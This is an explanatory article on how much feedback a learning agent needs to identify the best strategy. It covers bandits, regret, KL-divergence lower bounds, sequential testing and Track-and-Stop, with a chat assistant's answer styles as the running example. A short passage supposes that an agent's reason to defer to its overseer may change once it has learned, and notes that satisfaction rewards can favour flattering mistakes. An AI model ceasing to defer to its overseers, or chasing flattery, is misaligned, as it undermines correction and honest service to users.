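# How much feedback an agent needs before it can tell good strategies from bad ones

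## What it means to learn which strategy is best

In learning theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions and then gets some information about how they turned out, such as a program, a robot or a doctor running a trial. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions. A strategy is a complete rule for acting, and feedback is any observation that carries information about how good a strategy is. An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know which strategy is best and can learn this only from feedback. Learning theory studies how much feedback that takes.

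The basic model, called the multi-armed bandit, dates from 1933. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives medical trials as its original application. Doctors want to find out which drug works while harming as few patients as possible. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. Researchers call a strategy an "arm" when it is a single choice repeated, and a "policy" when it is a rule covering many situations.

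### An assistant with several styles

Suppose a chat assistant can answer briefly, in detail, or with worked examples. After each answer, it learns only whether that user was satisfied. The reward is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not, so a style's average reward is the share of users it satisfies.

This feedback is noisy because users differ. A style that satisfies 70% of users will still disappoint some, and a poor style can do well for a while by chance. The assistant also gets feedback only on the answer it gave, so it never learns whether a disappointed user would have liked a different one. Slivkins contrasts this with an investor, who sees at the end of the day how every stock moved, including the ones the investor did not buy. The assistant therefore has to explore, which means giving some users a style that may well be worse. If it always answers briefly, it will never find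 out how well detailed answers work.

The simplest version of the model assumes that each style's satisfaction rate stays fixed and that every user is new and independent of the others. The second assumption often fails in real systems. Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, point out that a shop testing two versions of its app sees the same customers repeatedly, and ten purchases by one person are weaker evidence than ten purchases by ten people.

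### What counts as having learned

Leaving aside the third style, suppose brief answers satisfy 70% of users and detailed answers satisfy 60%. The gap, written Δ, is the difference in average reward between the best strategy and a given worse one, which here is 0.1. The assistant does not know the gap, which is part of what makes its task hard.

If the two styles satisfied exactly the same share of users, no amount of feedback could show which was better. Some theorists avoid this problem by assuming that there is a single best strategy. Others set a tolerance, ε, and accept any strategy that falls no more than ε below the best. With ε = 0.05, only the brief style is good enough. With ε = 0.15, either style is, and an assistant given this information could pick one without any feedback.

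Even with a tolerance of ε, an unlucky run of users can always make the worse style look better, so theorists also set an error probability, δ, the allowed chance that the agent's final answer is wrong. An agent that ends up within ε of the best strategy with probability at least 1 − δ is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) traces the idea to Leslie Valiant's work on classification, which other researchers later adapted to agents that make decisions in sequence.

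The guarantee has to hold in every environment under consideration, not only the agent's own. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) makes this part of the definition. The agent has rules for choosing what to try next, when to stop and which option to name as best, and it must be wrong with probability at most δ whatever the true averages are. An assistant that names "brief" without consulting any users is right in the example but fails this standard, because it would also name "brief" where detailed replies were better.

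### Three ways of counting

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, set out the three usual measures side by side. The stopping count is the amount of feedback the agent collects before it stops and names a winner. The mistake count is the number of steps on which the agent acts worse than ε below the best. Regret is the total reward lost over time compared with always using the best strategy:

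R(T) = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T),

where μ* is the average reward of the best strategy and μₜ that of the strategy the agent used at step t. The general term for the feedback needed to reach a stated standard is sample complexity. Readers should be careful with it, since the literature uses it for the stopping count and for the mistake count alike.

Suppose the assistant serves 1,000 users and gives 100 of them detailed answers. Its regret is 100 × 0.1 = 10, or ten fewer satisfied users on average. Its mistake count is 100 if ε is 0.05 and zero if ε is 0.15. It has no stopping count because it has not yet named a strategy as best.

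Regret does not distinguish a few large losses from many small ones. A regret of 10 could come from 20 answers in a dreadful style with a gap of 0.5, or from many more answers in a style with a smaller gap. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) object to this in *Unifying PAC and Regret* because, in medicine, a few severe complications are not interchangeable with many mild side effects. They also object that the mistake count ignores any shortfall within the tolerance ε, so an agent can stay ε/2 below the best strategy forever without being counted as making a mistake.

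The mistake count also doesn't show when the mistakes will happen. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) notes that any number of good steps can lie between one bad step and the next. An operator who knows that a system will make at most 100 more mistakes does not know whether the last one will come next week or in ten years.

Dann and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee both a finite number of mistakes at small tolerances and an expected regret that grows more slowly than time on all problems with two strategies and yes-or-no feedback. Suppose an agent tries the apparently worse strategy a limited number of times and then drops it permanently. In some other environment that strategy is the better one, but there is some chance that it looks bad in those few trials, and the agent then loses a little on every later step. To keep expected regret low in every environment, the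 agent must keep retrying the apparently worse strategy forever, and each retry may be a mistake.

Which measure to use depends on whether mistakes made during exploration matter. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares two cases. In a trial on severely ill patients, each wrong treatment does harm, so the aim is to keep regret low. In tests of a cosmetic cream, only the quality of the product finally sold matters.

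### Low regret without a winner

Now suppose the assistant serves 1,000 users but tries the detailed style on only ten of them, and six are satisfied. The other 990 get brief answers, and 693 are satisfied. Regret is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is very low.

Yet this assistant cannot tell which style is better. It has estimated the brief style's rate to within about three percentage points, but its estimate for the detailed style is very uncertain, because a style that satisfied 80% of users would still satisfy six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. Another 10,000 brief answers would make the brief style's estimate more precise but add no information about the detailed style. If the detailed style's true rate were 80%, the same behaviour would have a regret of 99 satisfied users instead of one. Calculating regret requires the true averages, which the agent does not have, so it cannot use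 its own regret to conclude that it has learned which strategy is best.

The low figure here is partly luck. A method that keeps regret low in every environment has to return to the detailed style now and then. But keeping regret low still conflicts with learning which strategy is best. Yang, Tan and Jin (2024), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, studied agents that must name the best strategy with error probability δ while losing as little reward as possible. For the agents with the least regret, the number of trials before stopping grows strictly faster than log(1/δ), the rate that agents can achieve if they ignore regret. Using the best strategy adds no regret, so a regret-minimising agent uses it heavily and gathers little evidence about the others. The increase in trials can be small. Their method exceeds the log(1/δ) rate only by a factor that grows like the square of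 log log(1/δ), which is very slow.

Degenne and colleagues found the same trade-off for tests with two options. They compared even sampling with UCB, a low-regret method that always picks the option with the highest plausible value. UCB's regret bound was half that of even sampling, but they could not guarantee a time by which it would identify the better option.

Choosing the best strategy is therefore different from being able to show that it is best. An agent may start using the best strategy, and keep using it, long before its data justify that conclusion.

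### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound on sample complexity is a proof that some method can succeed with a given amount of feedback, and the proof usually describes the method. A lower bound is a proof that no method can succeed with less than a certain amount, however much computing power it has. When the two amounts agree up to a constant factor, the question of how much feedback is needed is largely settled.

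A lower bound on the feedback needed applies to every method, including those nobody has invented. Proofs usually take two environments that produce nearly the same feedback but have different best strategies. A method that works in both must give a different answer in each, and it cannot do so reliably until it has seen enough feedback to tell them apart.

A worst-case bound concerns the hardest environment in a class. Slivkins proves, for instance, that with K strategies and T steps, every method has regret of at least order √(KT) in some environment, though it may do far better in most others. An instance-specific bound depends on the gaps between strategies in the particular environment and can be much smaller when those gaps are wide. An instance-specific lower bound can apply only to methods that perform decently across all environments, because an assistant that always answers briefly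 has zero regret wherever brief answers are best.

Small gaps affect the measures very differently. If two styles differ by 0.001, always choosing the worse one for 10,000 users leaves only ten fewer satisfied. But the feedback needed to identify the better style grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap. Since the gap can be arbitrarily small, the stopping count has no worst-case bound unless the agent has a tolerance ε. Worst-case results of this kind therefore contain ε where instance-specific ones contain Δ.

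### How much one observation is worth

Most of these lower bounds rest on a quantity called Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average evidence that one observation gives for one hypothesis over another when the first hypothesis is true. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to an observation x, then

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

with the sum running over everything the agent might observe.

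Suppose the detailed style really satisfies 60% of users, and the rival hypothesis is 70%. A dissatisfied user adds ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 to the evidence for the true hypothesis, and a satisfied user adds ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.154. The average per user is the divergence, 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, or about 0.023. If the true rate were 10% and the rival 90%, or the reverse, the average would be about 1.76, nearly eighty times as much. The divergence is not quite symmetric (swapping 60% and 70% gives 0.022), and it is zero exactly when both hypotheses predict the same feedback, in which case no amount of that kind of feedback will tell them apart.

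Evidence from independent observations adds up, so the KL divergence gives a lower bound on the number of tries an agent needs. Garivier and Kaufmann consider a rival environment in which a different strategy is best. For each strategy, they multiply the expected number of tries by the KL divergence between its true feedback and its feedback in the rival environment. The sum of these products must reach a threshold that depends only on the error probability δ. The threshold is about 2.65 when δ is 5% and close to ln(1/δ) when δ is very small.

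For the assistant, the rival that is hardest to rule out is one where brief answers still satisfy 70% of users and detailed answers satisfy slightly more. Brief answers provide no evidence against this rival. Detailed answers provide about 0.0226 each, so the assistant must give at least 117 of them on average before it can identify the better strategy with at most a 5% chance of error, whereas the careless assistant gave ten. Giving 117 detailed answers leaves about 12 fewer users satisfied than giving 117 brief ones. The regret bound of Yang and colleagues gives the same figure for this example.

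### Two things an agent may not know

So far, the assistant has been uncertain only about how users will respond to each style. The bandit model treats user satisfaction as the assistant's goal, which in practice may be wrong or only roughly right. Slivkins remarks that in web search, a numerical reward would only crudely approximate user satisfaction. Satisfaction may itself be a poor measure of what the people running the service want. They may care more that the answers are true, and some users are happiest with a flattering mistake.

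The overseer is the person whose wishes the agent is meant to serve, and who can correct or stop it. An agent can be uncertain about its overseer's intentions or about the world, and feedback that reduces one uncertainty may not reduce the other. After a million users, an assistant could predict satisfaction to three decimal places and still not know whether its overseer prefers correct answers even when they annoy people. An agent can also be told exactly what its overseer wants and have no idea how to achieve it.

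The uncertain period is the time, or the amount of feedback, an agent needs before it can reliably tell good strategies from bad ones. Its length matters for safety in part because the agent may do harm while it learns. It also matters because an agent that is unsure what its overseer wants has a reason to defer to the overseer's decision rather than act on its own estimate, and that reason may change once the agent has learned.

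## Two strategies with noisy results

Suppose an assistant has two strategies. Strategy A satisfies 55% of users and strategy B satisfies 50%, so the gap Δ is 0.05. The assistant doesn't know these figures and has to identify the better strategy with at most a 5% chance of being wrong (δ = 0.05).

### How many trials are enough

The simplest plan is to try each strategy on n users and pick the one that satisfies more of them. After 100 trials of each, A leads by five users on average, but the lead has a standard deviation of about seven, so B ties or leads roughly a quarter of the time. After 1,200 trials of each, A's average lead is 60 users, with a standard deviation of 24. The average lead grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to √n, so with enough trials the lead is much larger than the noise.

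Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. If m independent results each lie between 0 and 1, their sum exceeds its expected value by s or more with probability at most exp(−2s²/m). To apply it here, add the number of users B satisfied to the number A failed to satisfy. That is a sum of 2n results with an expected value of n − nΔ, and B looks at least as good as A exactly when the sum reaches n. So s = nΔ, m = 2n, and

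P(B looks at least as good) ≤ exp(−2(nΔ)²/2n) = exp(−nΔ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ)/Δ². For the example this is 3.00/0.0025, or about 1,200 trials of each strategy.

| Trials of each strategy | δ = 5% | δ = 0.5% | δ = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.05 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Δ = 0.025 | 4,800 | 8,500 | 12,200 |
| Δ = 0.01 | 30,000 | 53,000 | 76,000 |

Halving the gap Δ quadruples the number of trials needed. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds ln(10)/Δ² trials, or about 920 when the gap is 0.05. The number of trials therefore depends more on the size of the gap than on how certain the agent needs to be. With more than two strategies, the sum of the 1/Δ² terms is called the hardness, H.

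Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative count because it holds for every kind of result between 0 and 1. For these strategies, a normal approximation gives about 550 trials of each. This approximation changes the constant but not the dependence on Δ.

### Why every method pays 1/Δ²

A cleverer method cannot avoid the 1/Δ² law, even if it chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) proved this by establishing a lower bound in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*.

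The argument compares the true world, where A is better, with a hypothetical world where B is slightly better. The hypothetical world that is hardest to rule out puts both strategies near the midpoint of their true rates, with A at 52.5% and B slightly higher. A method that is right 95% of the time in both worlds must pick A with probability at least 0.95 in the true world and at most 0.05 in the hypothetical one.

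These two worlds are hard to tell apart. The average evidence per trial, or KL divergence, is only 0.00126 for A and 0.00125 for B.

How much evidence does the method need in total? Write E for the event that it names A, and L for the evidence it has gathered when it stops. Because evidence is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, any particular run of results is exp(−L) times as likely in the rival world as in the true one. This reweighting is called a change of measure. Averaging over the runs that end in E, and using the convexity of the exponential, gives

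P_rival(E) ≥ P_true(E) · exp(−average of L over those runs).

So the average of L over runs that name A is at least ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. By the same reasoning, the average over runs that name B is at least −2.94. Weighting these by 0.95 and 0.05 gives an overall average of at least 2.65, the threshold in Garivier and Kaufmann's bandit bound.

At roughly 0.00125 per trial, reaching 2.65 takes about 2,110 trials in total, or 1,055 of each strategy if the method splits them evenly. The Hoeffding plan uses 1,200 of each. (Kaufmann and colleagues round the threshold down to ln(1/(2.4δ)), which gives a slightly weaker bound of about 1,700 in total.)

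The two formulas are also nearly the same. Near 50%, the KL divergence between two rates that differ by x is about 2x². Each strategy's rate moves by Δ/2, so each trial contributes about Δ²/2 to the divergence, and the total number of trials must be at least 2 × 2.65/Δ². Hoeffding's total is 2 × 3.00/Δ².

Moving both strategies in the same rival world gives a higher bound than moving each one separately. If the rival world raised only B, B would have to move the full 0.05, and each trial of B would give four times as much evidence. Adding the bound from raising B to the one from lowering A gives only about 1,060 trials in total.

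The bound depends on the rates as well as the gap between them. If the strategies satisfied 6% and 1% of users, the gap would still be 0.05, but the bound for a method that tried them equally often would be only about 260 trials in total. It would be this low because successes are so rare at these rates that each one provides a lot of information.

The argument depends only on the probabilities of the feedback in the two worlds, so it also applies when an agent uses people's feedback to learn what they want.

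### What knowing the gap is worth

The lower bound of 2,110 appears to contradict the normal approximation, under which 550 trials of each strategy, or 1,100 in total, are enough.

The difference arises because the lower bound covers methods that are right 95% of the time whatever the two rates are. The plan with 550 trials doesn't guarantee this. In the rival world, where the rates are almost equal, it would name the wrong strategy nearly half the time. Both this plan and the Hoeffding plan work only for someone who already knows that the gap is at least 0.05.

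Suppose the assistant knows that one strategy has a 55% satisfaction rate and the other 50%, but not which is which. It then only has to rule out the possibility that the two rates are swapped. Each trial gives about 0.005 nats of evidence against that possibility, and the lower bound falls to about 530 trials in total. The bound still scales as 1/Δ², even though the assistant knows both rates.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, comes close to this figure. It adds up the evidence after every trial and stops once the total is large enough in either direction. On average it needs about half as many trials as the fixed plan of 1,100, because the evidence in some runs happens to be clear early. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the saving approaches three quarters as δ becomes very small.

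The gap is usually unknown, so someone running a fixed plan has to guess the smallest difference worth detecting. If the guess is too low, the test runs far longer than it needs to, and if it is too high, the test will probably miss the difference. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes this problem for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users.

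### Checking after every trial

An assistant that watches the results and stops as soon as there is a winner will often choose the wrong strategy if its rule for declaring a winner is too simple. For example, if it tried A and B in pairs and named whichever first took the lead, it would be wrong 45% of the time.

Waiting for a statistically significant lead is better but still unsafe. A standard 5% test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equal strategies if the experimenter looks once, at a time fixed in advance. Each additional look raises the chance of a false result. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys in which the feature under test had no effect on people's choices. They checked a 5% test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and it reported an effect at some point in about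 35% of the simulations. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) gives a worse example, in which a nominal 10% error rate reaches 70% after 500 observations.

Johari and colleagues point out that the error rate reaches 100% if the agent can keep collecting results and testing indefinitely. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. When two strategies are equally good, the lead fluctuates, and its swings keep returning to a size proportional to √(n ln ln n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. A standard test uses a threshold proportional to √n, so the lead eventually crosses it.

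The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when one strategy is better. In simulations with two strategies 0.01 apart, Kaufmann and colleagues repeatedly checked the results against a threshold suited to a single check, and the share of wrong answers could exceed δ.

One solution is to decide in advance when to check the results and to make each test stricter. Clinical trials do this, and the US Food and Drug Administration recommends it, but *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) calls such restrictions typically infeasible in online experiments.

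The other repair lets the experimenter check the results after every trial. The experimenter starts with a score of 1 and, after each result, multiplies it by the probability of that result if there is a difference, divided by its probability if there is none. When there is no difference, the expected score stays at 1 however long the experiment runs. Because the score is also never negative, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The experimenter can therefore stop and declare a difference when the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

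This version requires specifying the size of the difference to test for. When the size is unknown, the method averages the score over a range of possible sizes, and the average has the same property. Johari and colleagues built such a test into a commercial A/B testing platform. In the survey simulations of Molitor and colleagues, a test of this type kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

These tests also stop sooner when the true gap is larger than expected. When the real effect was 25% larger than the experimenters had planned for, Molitor and colleagues saved more than 20% of the planned sample on average. When it was two to three times larger, they saved about 65–80%.

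The disadvantage appears when the gap is close to what the experimenter expected. In 1970, Herbert Robbins proposed a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that, for normally distributed results, its average number of trials matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. At δ = 5%, the average is much further above the bound. In the 55–50 example, A's expected lead reaches Robbins's threshold after a total of roughly 9,100 trials. A tighter threshold that Kaufmann and colleagues proved safe reduces this to about 7,700. Another, which they tested only in simulations, would need about 4,200.

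### Farrell's extra cost

Some of this excess comes from loose proofs, but not all of it. In 1964, Farrell, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests*, proved that an agent that doesn't know the gap must pay slightly more than 1/Δ². *A nonasymptotic law of iterated logarithm for general M-estimators* (2019) restates the theorem for normally distributed observations with variance 1 and an unknown average Δ, which may be positive or negative. If a test gets the sign right with probability at least 1 − δ for every Δ other than zero, and T is the number of observations it uses, then

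limsup (as Δ → 0) of E[T] / (Δ⁻² ln ln Δ⁻²) ≥ 2 − 4δ.

In words, there are arbitrarily small gaps at which the average number of observations is at least about (2 − 4δ) · ln ln(1/Δ²)/Δ².

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) gives a proof that shows where the extra factor comes from. The proof covers tests that always stop eventually if there is a difference, and stop with probability at most δ if there is none. It uses a series of gaps, each much smaller than the last. For each gap Δ, the test usually stops within a window that runs from not long before 1/Δ² observations to not long after the test's average stopping time for that gap. If the gaps are far enough apart, the windows don't overlap.

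When there is no difference between the strategies, the chance that the same test stops in the window belonging to Δ is at least ¼ · exp(−2 · E[T] · KL), by a change of measure. Here E[T] is the test's average stopping time when the gap is Δ, and KL is the KL divergence, which is proportional to Δ². If E[T] were only a constant times 1/Δ², the product E[T] · KL would be constant, and every window would add at least a fixed positive amount to the chance of a false alarm. With enough windows, the total would exceed δ. The test must therefore wait for a growing multiple of 1/Δ² as the gap shrinks. The number of windows it has passed grows like ln(1/Δ), so keeping the sum of the exponentials below δ requires an extra factor of about ln ln(1/Δ).

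The extra factor arises because the agent doesn't know how small the gap might be. Agrawal and colleagues construct a problem in which the first observation reveals the size of the gap, and there the factor disappears. They also show that in the usual case it affects most small gaps but not necessarily all of them, because a method can be tuned to do well at a few. For the same reason, no algorithm can be optimal on every instance, although known algorithms for two strategies match the order of Farrell's bound, according to Chen and Li (2016) in *Open Problem*.

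The factor ln ln(1/Δ²) is small in practice. When the gap Δ shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005, the factor rises from 1.8 to 2.4, while 1/Δ² grows a hundredfold.

### When the strategies are equally good

If the gap is exactly zero, a method that must name the single best strategy will usually never stop.

This follows from the error guarantee. If B were better by a tiny amount, the method would name A with probability at most δ. Over any finite number of trials, the feedback would be almost the same as if the strategies were equal, so the method also names A with probability at most δ when they are equal. By the same argument, it names B with probability at most δ. It therefore stops with probability at most 2δ, so with δ = 5% it runs forever at least 90% of the time. Farrell gives the more general result that a test with error probabilities α and β never stops with probability at least 1 − α −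 β.

The assistant doesn't need to know the gap if it only has to name a strategy within a tolerance ε of the best. With ε = 0.05, it can try each strategy 1,200 times and name the one with the better average result. If the gap is larger than 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the chance of a wrong answer below 5%. If the gap is 0.05 or smaller, either answer is good enough. In general, each strategy needs ln(1/δ)/ε² trials, so a tolerance of 0.01 would take about 30,000.

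The assistant can also combine the two approaches and stop when it has either found a clear winner or shown that the gap is smaller than ε. This lets it stop early when the gap is large and keeps it from waiting forever when there is none.

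## Many strategies at once

Suppose the assistant now has 86 answer styles. The best satisfies 70% of users, another satisfies 65%, four satisfy 60%, sixteen satisfy 50% and the remaining 64 satisfy 30%, so the gaps from the best are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The assistant knows none of these figures and again has to name the best style with at most a 5% chance of error.

### Equal sampling

The simplest plan is still to try every style n times and pick the one with the best average. As before, a rival at gap Δ looks at least as good as the best style with probability at most exp(−nΔ²). But now 85 rivals each have a chance to look good by luck, and those chances add up. To keep the total below δ with K strategies, the plan has to hold each rival to δ/(K − 1), which takes

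n = ln((K − 1)/δ)/Δ²

trials of each strategy, where Δ is the smallest gap the plan must detect. If a tolerance ε is acceptable, ε takes the place of Δ. For a gap or tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 5%, the numbers are:

| Strategies (K) | Trials of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| 86 | 3,000 | 256,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 6,700 | 6.7 billion |

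With K strategies, the number of trials needed per strategy, n, grows only with the logarithm of K, so the total grows like K log K. Among K equally bad strategies, the luckiest one's average exceeds its true rate by an amount that grows like √(ln K/n). An agent that picks the highest average therefore has to raise n in proportion to ln K to keep that excess from growing.

### Median elimination

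Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent with a tolerance ε can avoid the log K. Their method, median elimination, works in rounds:

1. Give the first round a quarter of the tolerance and half of the error probability, so ε₁ = ε/4 and δ₁ = δ/2.
2. Try every remaining strategy (4/ε₁²) · ln(3/δ₁) times.
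3. Drop every strategy whose average in this round is below the median.
4. Multiply the round's tolerance by 3/4, halve its error probability, and repeat until one strategy is left.

In each round, the best remaining strategy only has to stay out of the bottom half, so it can survive even if one or two worse strategies score higher by luck.

The first round can fail in two ways. The best strategy's average may fall more than ε₁/2 below its true rate, which happens with probability at most δ₁/3. Alternatively, enough bad strategies (those more than ε₁ below the best) may overtake it to fill the top half. Each bad strategy overtakes it with probability at most δ₁/3, so on average at most Kδ₁/3 of them do. By Markov's inequality, the chance that K/2 or more do so is at most 2δ₁/3. The round therefore fails with probability at most δ₁, whatever K is. If neither failure happens, the survivors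 include a strategy within ε₁ of the best, even if the best one is eliminated. Over all the rounds, the tolerances add up to at most ε and the error probabilities to at most δ.

The total cost stays in proportion to K because the later rounds get cheaper. The shrinking tolerance multiplies the trials per strategy by 16/9 each round, but the number of strategies halves, so each round costs about 8/9 as much as the one before. (The shrinking error probability adds a little, but too slowly to matter.) The sum is of order

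(K/ε²) · ln(1/δ).

Median elimination improves how the number of trials grows with the number of strategies, but its constants are enormous. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first round alone takes about 122,600 trials of each strategy, while equal sampling takes 3,000 of each for 86 strategies. Equal sampling would need fewer trials for any number of strategies below about 10¹³¹. Median elimination matters because it shows that the logarithm isn't inherent in the problem.

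### A matching lower bound

In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of (K/ε²) · ln(1/δ) trials. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved this in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* by applying the two-world argument once for each strategy. In their base world, one coin is slightly better than the others, which are all fair. Each fair coin has a rival world in which that coin is the best and nothing else changes. Only tosses of that coin distinguish its rival world from the base world, so the agent has to toss each coin enough times to rule out its rival world.

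An earlier version of the bound covered only error probabilities above 1/K. It therefore left open whether, at smaller error probabilities δ, an agent needs the extra ln(1/δ) in feedback for every strategy or only once. Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed that the agent needs it for every strategy.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the same reasoning with the two-strategy threshold of 2.65 gives a lower bound of 130 trials for each inferior strategy. The upper and lower bounds "match" only in that their ratio stays bounded as K, ε and δ change. For these values, the ratio is around a thousand or more.

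The agent needs fewer trials if it knows the list of rates but not which strategy has which. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the expected number of trials is then of order (K + ln(1/δ))/ε². An agent that knows the top rate can find a promising candidate with modest confidence and then check only whether that candidate reaches the top rate, so it needs the extra trials for high confidence on one strategy instead of all K. An agent that doesn't know the top rate must also rule out that each of the other strategies is better than its candidate.

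### Why close rivals dominate the cost

The worst case puts every rival right at the edge of the tolerance. Most environments are easier, because an agent can discard a bad strategy early. Even-Dar and colleagues also analysed a method that does this, successive elimination. It tries all the remaining strategies in turn, keeps a margin of error around each average, and drops a strategy once its average trails the leader's by two margins. A rival at gap Δ survives for roughly 1/Δ² trials, times a logarithm. The total is therefore of order

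Σ (1/Δ²) · ln(K/(δΔ)),

with the sum running over the rivals. Apart from the logarithm, this sum is the hardness H. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a lower bound of the same kind for each particular environment. Up to a constant, the agent needs at least H · ln(1/δ) trials, leaving out rivals that are far below the best. When the agent has a tolerance ε, no strategy contributes more than 1/ε² to the sum.

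Because each term grows as the inverse square of the gap, a few close rivals usually account for most of H. With ten rivals at gaps of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and so on up to 0.5, H is about 620, and the closest rival contributes 400 of it. A hundred more strategies at a gap of 0.5 would add another 400, the same as one more rival at 0.05. The number of strategies is therefore a poor predictor of how long an agent will take to find the best one.

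In the example with 86 styles, each group of more distant rivals is just large enough to add as much to H as the closest rival. The one rival at 0.05 adds 400, as do the group of four at 0.1, the group of 16 at 0.2 and the group of 64 at 0.4, so H is 1,600.

### Track-and-Stop

H gives the cost only up to a constant. Garivier and Kaufmann found the exact constant for very small error probabilities, along with a method that attains it. They start from their lower bound, in which the evidence against every rival world must reach a threshold (2.65 for δ = 5%). If wₐ is the share of trials that goes to strategy a, each trial gives on average Σ wₐ · KL(μₐ, λₐ) of evidence against a rival world λ, where μₐ is the strategy's true rate and λₐ its rate in that world. The rival world with the least evidence against it sets the pace, so the agent should choose its shares to make that minimum as large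 as possible:

1/T\* = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ · KL(μₐ, λₐ).

Garivier and Kaufmann call T\* the characteristic time. Every method that meets the error guarantee needs, on average, at least T\* times the threshold in trials. For normally distributed results with variance σ², T\* lies between 2σ² · (H + 1/Δ₂²) and twice that amount, where Δ₂ is the gap between the best and second-best strategies. The 1/Δ₂² term accounts for trials of the best strategy.

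At the best split, the evidence that the leader is really better accumulates at the same rate against every rival. For the 86 styles, treating the results as normal with variance ¼ (the most a yes-or-no result can have), T\* is about 1,440 and the lower bound is about 3,800 trials, divided like this:

| Styles | Gap | Share of H | Trials of each style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best | none | none | 1,090 |
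| 1 | 0.05 | 400 | 1,030 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 400 | 150 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 400 | 34 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 400 | 8 |

More than half of the trials go to the top two styles. A method that tried all 86 styles equally often would need at least 91,000 trials, whatever rule it used for stopping.

The agent can't compute these shares in advance because they depend on the rates it is trying to learn. Track-and-Stop instead recalculates them after each trial, using the rates estimated so far, and then tries the strategy furthest behind its share. With this rule alone, a good strategy with a few bad early results would get a tiny share, and its estimate might never recover. So if any strategy has had fewer than about √t of the first t trials, the agent tries the least-tried one next. These forced trials become a vanishing fraction of the total, but they guarantee that every estimate eventually becomes accurate.

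The stopping rule, which goes back to Herman Chernoff's work in 1959, compares the current leader with each rival in turn. It asks how much better the data fit the hypothesis that the leader is ahead than the hypothesis that it is level or behind. For a leader a and a rival b, with Nₐ and N_b trials and averages mₐ and m_b, the logarithm of that ratio is

Z = Nₐ · KL(mₐ, m) + N_b · KL(m_b, m),

where m is the average of the two strategies' results pooled together. The agent stops when the smallest Z over all rivals exceeds a threshold, and names the leader. For yes-or-no results, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that a threshold of ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) keeps the error below δ, whatever rule the agent uses to choose its trials.

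As δ goes to zero, the average number of trials divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T\*. No method can do better than this limit in any environment with a single best strategy.

At ordinary error probabilities, Track-and-Stop can need many more trials than the lower bound. If it used the ideal shares from the start in the 86-style example, its expected evidence would reach the proven threshold after about 26,000 trials, seven times the lower bound. The threshold is then 18.3, of which only 3.0 comes from ln(1/δ). The rest accounts for the number of rivals and the repeated checking. In simulations with four and five strategies, a much lower threshold of ln((ln t + 1)/δ) still seemed stricter than necessary, though Garivier and Kaufmann hadn't proved it safe. That threshold would reduce the 86-style figure to about 7,600 trials.

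### The cost of not knowing the gaps

Optimality as δ goes to zero doesn't account for the feedback an agent uses to learn how large the gaps are, because with the environment held fixed, ln(1/δ) eventually outgrows that amount and everything else. An agent that only needs to be 95% sure may use a good part of its feedback to learn the sizes of the gaps.

In 2016, Chen and Li conjectured a formula for this cost. Sort the rivals into groups by gap, with each group covering a factor of two, such as gaps from 1/16 to 1/8. Let pᵣ be the fraction of H that comes from group r. The gap entropy is

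Ent = Σ pᵣ · ln(1/pᵣ).

It is zero if all the rivals are in one group, and ln d if d groups contribute equally. The conjecture was that the feedback needed in each environment is of order

H · (ln(1/δ) + Ent).

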